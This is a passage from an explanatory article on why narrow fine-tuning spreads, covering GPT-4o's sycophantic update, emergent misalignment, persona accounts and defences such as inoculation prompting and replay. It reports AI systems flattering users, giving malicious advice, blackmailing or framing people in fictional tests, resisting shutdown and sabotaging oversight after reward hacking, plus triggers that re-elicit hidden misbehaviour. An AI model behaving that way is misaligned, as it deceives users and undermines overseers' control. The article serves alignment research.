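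The resulting habits can have strange boundaries. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials. It also always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording, and they couldn't trace the cause because Anthropic's training data isn't public. The habit is too broad, since it makes the model reject a correct sum, but too narrow to be a general policy of disagreeing with users.

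Such habits can also distort test scores. When Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training, the model's answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, which had different training, hardly changed. Murray and colleagues found these patterns in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and further training with DPO and reinforcement learning weakened some and strengthened others.

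### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it conspicuously sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an early statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback. It later gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

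The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one two points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training now favors flattery even though neither reward has changed. Reinforcement learning has this effect on every prompt where the two kinds of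 answer compete.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the update. The automatic tests mostly looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. One measure in such trials is the share of thumbs-up ratings, which were unlikely to reveal the fault because the same ratings had rewarded it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release and has since called the decision to launch wrong.

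OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown. In Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's tests of ordinary preference training, models also seemed to become more willing to agree with users, which suggests that ratings of this kind could have that effect.

### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

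Training on English comparisons reduced toxic text in 17 languages, and a reward used to train one ChatGPT personality increased mentions of goblins in all the others. Both changed answers far outside the training conditions, quite possibly by the same mechanism, so the amount of spread doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Toxic abuse is unwelcome almost everywhere, so the effects of training against it can hardly spread too far. Training a model to refuse can affect requests it should answer, because a refusal can be right for one request and wrong for another that shares most of its words. This difference might also explain why training against toxic text carried over between languages better than refusals did. A model can use some words less often without judging the request, but to refuse correctly it must judge which requests to refuse.

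When a correction does have a limit, the training data need to make it clear. The invention examples went wrong because nearly every question in that form had a false premise, and adding questions with true premises helped. Kim and Kim's reasons also made the limit clearer, by tying each refusal to a particular harm. But counterexamples aren't always enough. Adding harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, to the SFT data made no difference to Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench, but changing how the model represented them made a large difference.

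The goblin and flattery failures are of a different kind, because the reward itself was wrong. If the goblins had stayed within the Nerdy personality, its users would still have seen too many of them, and GPT-4o should not have encouraged people's anger on any prompt. Methods that limit spread can reduce the damage from a bad reward, but fixing the problem requires a better reward.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can spot the harmful cases by reading the training data. They had AI systems search for ordinary-looking datasets that cause unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and collected 6,575 of them. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 datasets picked out a behaviour that the data caused in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would give 50 percent. A leading language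 model did so in 86 percent.

Ye and colleagues searched for data that would fool readers, so most real datasets should be easier to judge. But a dataset can have unexpected effects even when nobody chose it to mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills and discovered only after releasing the model that the data had made it more dishonest.

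## When narrow training changes a model's general character

Training on one subject sometimes changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects, as the business-skills data did in Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers have produced much stranger cases. In these, the affected questions have hardly any words in common with the training data, so shared wording can't explain the changes. The most popular explanation is that training changes the character in which the model writes all its answers.

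### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley, Warncke and colleagues found the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the trained models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to harmful behaviour in general.

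According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear with two control datasets. One contained secure code, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The other contained insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, which gave a helpful assistant a good reason to write it. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset gave harmful answers to test questions that also mentioned an educational purpose.

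Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, car maintenance and science. For each kind, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They tested the trained models on 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers made the models misaligned, and training on correct answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

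Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training cannot fully explain the misalignment.

Some of the effect may still come from the model returning to its pretrained behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misaligned models had a weak tendency to do worst on the same questions as their pretrained versions, with an average correlation of 0.30 on the two larger question sets. They also trained models on human answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also did, to a lesser degree.

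### A model in the nineteenth century

Harmless training data can also change a model's general character. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For instance, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The researchers call such effects weird generalisation.

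*The Persona Selection Model* recounts another of their experiments, in which they trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt set the year to 1984, the setting of the first film, the model behaved like the evil Terminator instead. This result is harder to explain by similarity, because if training simply made answers like the trained ones more likely, the model should have been good in 1984 too.

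Many different datasets can cause weird generalisation. Ye and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking training data that would produce each of eight behaviours, including nineteenth-century speech. For that behaviour, they found more than 500 datasets of about 150 examples each. They had searched using one small model, but 85 percent of these datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. Across all eight behaviours, 72 percent did. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again.

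### One speaker for every answer

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a single explanation for insecure code and old bird names. Pretraining text comes from countless people and fictional characters, so a model learns to continue text in the voice of any of them. These voices are its personas. Later training picks out and refines one persona, the Assistant, which then answers the users. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and we can write the update as Bayes' rule:

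P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona),

where x is the prompt and y the answer in the training data.

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer rather than a saboteur. A careful programmer leaves a security flaw in 5 percent of answers, and a saboteur in 50 percent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the saboteur by ten. After two insecure answers, the odds are about even, and after four they are about 100 to 1 for the saboteur, who would presumably give bad medical advice as well. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters would write it, so the odds don't change, which accounts for the result of the educational control.

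Real fine-tuning doesn't fit this account so neatly. After training on bad medical advice, one version of Olmo 3.1 gave harmful answers to only 4.5 percent of the standard test questions. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only an update of this kind. They also point out that insecure code fits several characters, including a malicious one and a merely sarcastic one.

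The best evidence for the persona account comes from GPT-4o's internal activations. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. The autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on a character the model could already write.

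### How far the character reaches

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that whether a model gives harmful answers after narrow training depends heavily on how close the question is to the training data. If a single evil character answered every question, harmful answers should appear on all subjects. They used six models with 14 to 32 billion weights and four datasets, one of insecure code and three of bad advice, in 12 combinations. A malicious assistant could have answered all 822 of their test prompts harmfully. They ran each test prompt through the original model and measured how far its activations were from the average for the training prompts. After the training, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. For the original models' answers, the correlation was −0.07.

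Averaging the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and choosing the best layer for each model probably made the correlation look stronger. But the pattern appeared in many layers, and the distances were measured in the model before training, so they do predict the harm scores.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote questions and answers as programming tasks with the same content. For example, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns the favourite kind of music. On average, such format changes cut misalignment by about half. If we can infer from the content what sort of person is speaking, we should be able to do so in either format.

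They also compared the fine-tuned models with original models prompted to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harm on this test was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. However, the average for the prompted models is a poor summary, because the correlation was −0.66 for one of the four and +0.69 for another.

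The evidence also conflicts on whether different datasets produce the same internal change. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Li and colleagues, working with Olmo, extracted a direction of misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's harmful answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, whereas removing its own direction cut them to 1.3 percent. The two studies used different models and different ways of finding the directions, so both findings may be correct.

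These results count against a single persona that behaves the same way everywhere, but Marks and colleagues don't claim there is one. In their account, training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the prompt affects which one answers. This makes the account more plausible but harder to test, since researchers can attribute each unexpected answer to a different persona. They can at least use the distance measure to predict which questions are most at risk.

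### Why training finds the broad solution

A model trained to write insecure code could learn only that, or its general character could change too. Soligo and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that the broad change is easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

A toy case suggests why narrow training can change a model's general character. Suppose two equally strong features affect the answer to every coding request. One represents an untrustworthy speaker and also affects ordinary conversation, while the other is specific to code. Training on insecure code changes the weights on both features equally, because both help to predict the answers, so half of the change also affects ordinary conversation. Changing only the weight on the code feature would produce the same coding answers without this effect, but the weight vector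 would have to move 1.41 times as far. Gradient descent makes the smaller change, as it did when the correction for the Earth also changed the answer for Mars.

Marks and colleagues similarly argue that a pretrained model can already simulate many personas, so adjusting one of them is a simple way to fit new training data. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of starting again each time. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. It too became misaligned, although a reward is a single number and gives far less information than a written answer. They take this to mean that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

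Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better. They varied only the schedule and used only one dataset, so a narrower solution may still exist.

The toy case also predicts that adding ordinary conversations with good answers to the training data would hold the first feature in place, so the model would have to rely on the second and would misbehave only when something in the prompt resembles code. Dubiński and colleagues found almost exactly this when they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. Even with 90 percent insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary test questions. When they asked it to answer the same questions as a Python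 string, the rate was 25 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was still 22 percent.

### What happens to Mars

The gradient account and the persona account mostly describe the same process at different levels. The one-step formula predicts spillover from gradient similarity, but it doesn't explain why two prompts have similar gradients. A request for code and a question about getting rich may have similar gradients because the answers to both depend on features that represent the speaker. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. In their models, fine-tuning shifted activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike for prompts whose activations had overlapped more before training.

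The two accounts conflict only if we add a guess about what makes gradients similar. For the Earth correction, guessing that similarity depends on the wording leads to different predictions than guessing that it depends on the speaker.

| Question | If gradients follow wording | If gradients follow the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of Mars (right exponent 23) | Moves towards 24 | Stays at 23, or moves towards it |
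| Density of the Earth | Hardly changes | Moves towards 5,500 kg per cubic metre |
| Boiling point of alcohol | Hardly changes | Slightly more likely to be right |

The predictions in the last column assume that the model has already learned the right figures and was writing as a careless person. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a character in a story says that water boils at 50 °C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. If the model gave 6 × 10²² kg because it had learned the wrong number, correcting it would teach it a fact about the Earth but little about the speaker.

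Correcting a model with one true answer should hardly change its character, even if the model was being careless, because a finished chatbot already writes as someone who tries to be accurate. False corrections are more worrying. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers about science made it malicious, as did wrong answers in some other subjects, so training a model on thousands of wrong planetary masses might harm its behavior well beyond astronomy.

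### Where the persona account struggles

If training selects a familiar kind of person, we should be able to guess some of its side effects. Terry guessed that a model trained to favor a region's sports teams would also take on that region's politics. One model was trained to favor coastal teams and another to favor Southern teams, each on fewer than 100 answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" Neither took on its region's politics, and their political answers mostly became less certain. Asked to rate its support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, the original model almost always answered 9, while the trained models occasionally answered 1. When one of them had to explain its 1, it replied that the answer should have been 9.

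Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually avoided doing, or may simply have become less coherent. We could explain the first change as a new persona, an opinionated sports fan, but only after the fact. The persona that seemed likely beforehand did not appear.

Side effects also depend on the training method. When Hunter and colleagues strengthened the same traits with SFT and with GRPO, the patterns of side effects had a rank correlation of only 0.42, well below the correlation between different models trained with SFT. They argue that this challenges a strong version of the persona account, since strengthening the same trait should select much the same character with either method. A defender could reply that SFT used answers from another writer while GRPO used the model's own, so the two methods gave different evidence about the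 character giving the answers.

Some of their results are also odd for a human character. Training a model to claim sentience often made it more power-seeking, as a reader of science fiction might expect. But SFT for virtue ethics made models more spiteful, and SFT for cooperation made them less agreeable.

### Are these models good stand-ins?

Most of these experiments train a finished model on a single kind of data, which developers rarely do. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after the narrow training and compared the activations on the first few tokens. When they added the difference back into a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista,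 it talked about high-growth stocks.

Given these differences, an AI agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. Agents that could only question the models succeeded in 39 percent at best. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to produce whatever all the training examples share, regardless of the prompt. Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic examples of what ordinary training does.

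The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small changes to the training data had large effects. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses.

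Still, more realistic data may hide the problem from ordinary tests instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful.

Wang and colleagues also tried training closer to what developers do, rewarding models on real coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage human oversight, though they did not become malicious in general.

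## How to keep a correction within its scope

An ordinary correction does not penalise the model for changing its answer about Mars. The most direct remedy is to add the Mars question to the training data with the answer the model should keep giving. Someone then has to decide which other answers should stay the same and which should change along with the answer about the Earth. Other methods require fewer of these decisions in advance, but each requires the developer to know something else about the correction's purpose.

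### Examples on both sides of the line

In 2024, Stephan and colleagues automated the writing of such examples with a method called C3PO. It starts from one sentence of feedback, such as the request for bare code in reply to Python questions. GPT-4 lists the kinds of prompt the feedback might apply to, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts of each kind. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. The model first answers every prompt without the feedback. It is then given the feedback and revises only its in-scope answers, so people don't have to write or rate any answers.

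Training minimises

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope).

The DPO term favours each revised answer over the original. The two SFT terms, weighted by the constants λ₁ and λ₂, train the model on its own old answers. Because the model generated these answers itself, the SFT gradients cancel when averaged over many samples, so these terms have almost no effect at first. Once the DPO term has changed the model's answers to those prompts, the SFT terms start to pull the model back toward its old answers.

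Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 pieces of feedback. GPT-4 or a simple rule scored each new answer from −1 to 1 on how much better it followed the feedback than the old answer did. The second column below shows the average size of this change, ignoring its sign, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts.

| Method | Follows the feedback in scope | Changes elsewhere |
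|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| SFT on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus SFT on old answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

According to the abstract, C3PO reduces overgeneralisation by 30 percent compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The scores in the table fall by more, from 0.50 to 0.15. C3PO followed the feedback somewhat less well than the prompted model.

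The last two rows differ only in the two SFT terms. DPO alone changed the answers to the other prompts a great deal, but the columns aren't strictly comparable, since opposite changes cancel in the first and add up in the second. More surprisingly, the SFT terms also improved the in-scope answers. Perhaps DPO alone had made the model's answers worse in general, and training on ordinary answers prevented that.

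The model followed the feedback much less when Stephan and colleagues trained it to match the old model's whole probability distribution on out-of-scope prompts, a stricter constraint than training on one sampled answer to each.

In the Earth example, the feedback could be "The Earth's mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kg, not 6 × 10²² kg". The in-scope prompts would include paraphrases of the original question and questions about the Earth's density and the Earth–Moon mass ratio. With the right mass in its prompt, the model could revise its answer about the density, so training would cover this consequence directly. The near-scope prompts would include questions about the mass of Mars and the length of the Earth's year.

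If GPT-4 puts the Earth–Moon ratio among the near-scope prompts, training will preserve the wrong answer, 0.8. The SFT terms will also preserve any errors the model already made about Mars. Someone who knows the subject should check both how the prompts were sorted and the model's old answers. Stephan and colleagues tested the method on feedback about how to answer, so how well it works for facts is unknown.

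### What protecting Mars does to Venus and bread

A protected example affects other prompts through gradient similarity, just as a correction does. The linear model from earlier outputs an exponent as a single number, and the similarity between its Earth and Mars prompts is 0.8. We raise the Earth's exponent by 2, first by training on the Earth prompt alone and then with Mars in the training set at its old value. The table shows how much each exponent changes.

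| Prompt | Similarity to Earth | Similarity to Mars | Earth alone | Earth and Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Earth | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Mass of Mars | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Mass of Venus | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| Weight of a loaf of bread | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Protecting the Mars answer also protects the Venus answer a little, because the two are similar. The bread answer moves almost three times as far as before, because the weights have to change more to correct the Earth answer without changing the Mars answer, and nothing in the training data stops those changes from affecting bread. These similarities are invented, and with other values the bread answer could have moved less than before. But the example shows why a developer should protect a variety of prompts, including some that have nothing to do with planets, and test on prompts they did not protect.

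### Penalties and replayed data

A developer who can't list the prompts to protect can add a general penalty on change to the loss. The simplest and weakest version penalises movement of the weights. It gives two equally large weight changes the same penalty, even if one alters the answer about Mars and the other alters no answer besides the corrected one. The tangent-space bound also showed that spillover can persist even when the weights barely move. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to each weight according to how much that weight matters to earlier tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues note that this can be seen as an approximate penalty on changes in the answers.

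A developer who penalises changed answers directly must choose which prompts to measure the changes on. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task because a large model has too many old tasks to check. Chen and colleagues found that this measure correlated only moderately (0.52) with what their models forgot. For a single correction, the developer can usually identify the prompts most at risk, such as questions about the masses of the other planets, and measure the change on those.

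Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on the same data in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. A good defence would let the model learn this narrow task without giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. To test learning on harmless data, they also trained it on algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might stand for division.

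The answer penalty was the KL divergence between the new and old models on the training prompts. A second penalty discouraged changes in the model's activations. The third and fourth defences mixed in ordinary chat examples, which made up 5 percent of the data. The table averages the results over the four harmful datasets and the three levels of swapped algebra.

| Percent | Harmful answers, unrelated questions | Harmful answers, trained subject | Swapped algebra right |
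|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| Penalty on changed answers | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Random chat examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Selected chat examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 |

The answer penalty nearly stopped the spread, but the model also learned only about half of the narrow lesson and none of the swapped algebra. The penalty can block learning because it measures change on the prompts whose answers are supposed to change. The less probable the right answer was initially, the more divergence it takes to reach it, so the penalty resists a correction most where the model was most confidently wrong. The penalty did no harm when Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on a Faroese reading test, so it is still unclear how often it would obstruct ordinary lessons. C3PO avoids the problem by protecting only prompts outside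 the correction's scope.

A penalty on KL divergence may keep a correction within its scope only while the penalty is applied, so later training on the same corrections without it could undo the protection. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, such a penalty can keep a harmful behavior narrow when a model learns it, but the behavior becomes general if training continues without the penalty.

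Mixing in chat examples, often called replay, worked better in this comparison. The selection method first trains several deliberately faulty models, and then scores each candidate chat example d by

s(d) = [L_faulty(d) − L_good(d)] / [L_good(d) + ε],

where L_faulty is the average loss of the faulty models, L_good is the loss of the sound model and ε is a small constant. A high score means that a faulty model would be unlikely to give this answer, so training on it counters the fault. Kaczér and colleagues dropped refusals from the selection because they tended to make answers to general questions incoherent. The faulty models used for selection had never trained on the dataset under test, so the method doesn't require knowing the exact lesson, only the kind of fault to expect. Its costs are 5 percent more training data and one pass over the candidate examples with each model.

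To apply this to the Earth example, the developer could train a copy of the model to overstate every planet's mass, then look for ordinary questions that the copy answers worse than the original does. This would find vulnerable prompts that a person might not think of.

Kaczér and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once and measured the spread with eight questions, each in three formats. Dubiński and colleagues give a reason to test more widely. They trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Afterward, the models could pass the ordinary tests but still give harmful answers when the prompt contained cues from coding. Replaying ordinary chat after a batch of corrections could similarly fix the answers about bread but leave the errors about planets.

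### Asking for the side effect during training

Replay adds training data that contradict the unwanted lesson. Inoculation prompting keeps the same answers but changes the prompts to ask for the unwanted feature, so that the feature looks like a response to an instruction. Two groups published this method under the same title in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often still used capitals. Similarly, telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant made training on insecure code affect its behaviour on other subjects much less, though it still learned to write the insecure code.

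Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. In the one-step formula, it shrinks the gap G between what the model predicts and what the training answer contains. Suppose the corrected answer about the Earth is one short sentence, but the developer doesn't want every answer to become short. Adding "Answer in one short sentence" to the training prompt might raise the probability of stopping after that sentence from 10 to 95 percent. The gap at that point then falls from 0.9 to 0.05, so training pushes the model much less towards short answers, while the gap at the exponent stays about the same.

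Their experiments support this explanation. An instruction that described the coding errors reduced the spread, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention the errors had no such effect, so a different training prompt isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, they first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and then "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

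Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can still learn something useful from flawed answers. They trained Qwen2-7B on programs that were all rigged to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs, and they tried four instructions in the training prompts that asked for such programs. With two of the instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had presumably learned the format and syntax but not the cheating.

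Wichers and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which users gave the right answer to a maths problem and the model praised them. The model learned to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. They recommend trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most strongly. In four of the five cases they checked, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked in training (0.57 to 0.90). The rule failed for a pretrained model that didn't follow instructions.

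The developer has to know the side effect beforehand and be able to describe it. That is easy when the side effect is brevity but hard when it is something stranger. According to the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey did not predict that narrow harmful training would make models broadly misaligned. It is also hard to see which instruction would keep the correction from changing the answer about Mars. "Add two to the exponent for every planet" would make even the correct answer about the Earth unsurprising, so the model might learn little from it.

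Inoculated models also tend to still show the unwanted behaviour under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against the effects of insecure code could still give broadly harmful answers when told "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that instructions similar in form to the inoculation can trigger the behaviour even if they mean the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that include reasoning, generally made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

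In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the best predictor of the behaviour was how closely the model's activations on a new prompt matched its activations on the training prompts, ahead of similarity in wording or meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the English instruction with an invented token, but prompts that used related words such as "quarantine" still raised the misalignment score on unfamiliar questions from 0.17 to 0.37. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair that puts the inoculation back into the prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the inoculation. This resembles C3PO's protection of old answers and also requires knowing which prompts to protect.

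### Training on the reason

A developer can explain what a correction is for without listing the prompts it applies to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used explanations to fix a serious fault in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests, the model sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to protect its goals.

Training a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the training answers also included the assistant's discussion of its values and an explanation of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1 percent.

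A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens did equally well. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical problem, rather than facing one itself. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader set of alignment tests. Training on data close to the original test had fixed mainly the behaviour that the test measured.

The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. But rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, and the earlier answers with explanations came from a different prompt than those without. The experiments show that training on better answers affects behaviour on a wider range of questions, but they only suggest that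 the reasons made those answers better.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Documents taught the constitution's content more reliably than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suspect that a model trained on the question-and-answer version may partly learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

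They wanted the lesson to spread beyond the examples, whereas Kim and Kim's explanations kept refusals from spreading too far. The two results are compatible because a reason applies to every case it fits, and there may be more or fewer of those than cases that resemble the example.

Including the right reason in the training answer might correct the model's figure for the Earth's mass without changing its correct figure for Mars. For example, the answer could derive the mass from the surface gravity g and the radius R, using M = gR²/G, where G is the gravitational constant. With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and R = 6,400 km, this gives 6 × 10²⁴ kg. For Mars, where g is 3.7 and R is 3,390 km, the same formula gives the correct 6.4 × 10²³ kg. A model that learned the derivation would have grounds to keep its answer about Mars, but one that learned only the final number might still move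 its exponent for Mars towards 24. Nobody seems to have tested this on facts. A bad explanation, such as "the exponent was two too low", could also do harm because the model could apply it equally well to every planet.

### Steering during training

Inoculation can also take place inside the network. Kaczér and colleagues tested a technique called preventive steering, which uses a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted trait. To find the direction for "evil", they had a model answer the same questions under an evil prompt and a helpful prompt, then averaged the difference in activations at one layer:

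e = average of (h_evil − h_helpful).

During training, they replaced each activation h at that layer with h + αe, where e is the direction for the trait and α sets the strength. They stopped adding αe after training. Because αe already produces the trait during training, the weights change less to produce it, much as instructing a model to speak Spanish during training leaves it less Spanish to learn. Computing e took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

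On the four harmful datasets, steering reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions from 18.8 to 0.8 percent on average, while an inoculation prompt reduced them to 11.5 percent. The prompt did better on a larger model. With steering, the model still learned to write insecure code, but it learned much less from the other three datasets. For legal advice, for example, harmful answers on the trained subject fell from 22.7 to 3.9 percent. Steering didn't interfere with learning the swapped algebra, perhaps because that lesson had nothing to do with evil.

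Steering failed badly with reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66 to 91 percent. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66 percent, and with strong steering it fell to 38 percent. In reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it produces itself, so steering probably spoiled the training data. Using an inoculation prompt or mixing in chat examples did not cause this damage.

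For this method, the developer needs examples that clearly show the unwanted trait, but not a list of prompts. For planets, these might be answers that overstate every mass, paired with correct ones. The resulting direction could easily include the correct change to the Earth's mass too, and steering would then block the correction along with its side effects.

### Corrections outside the weights

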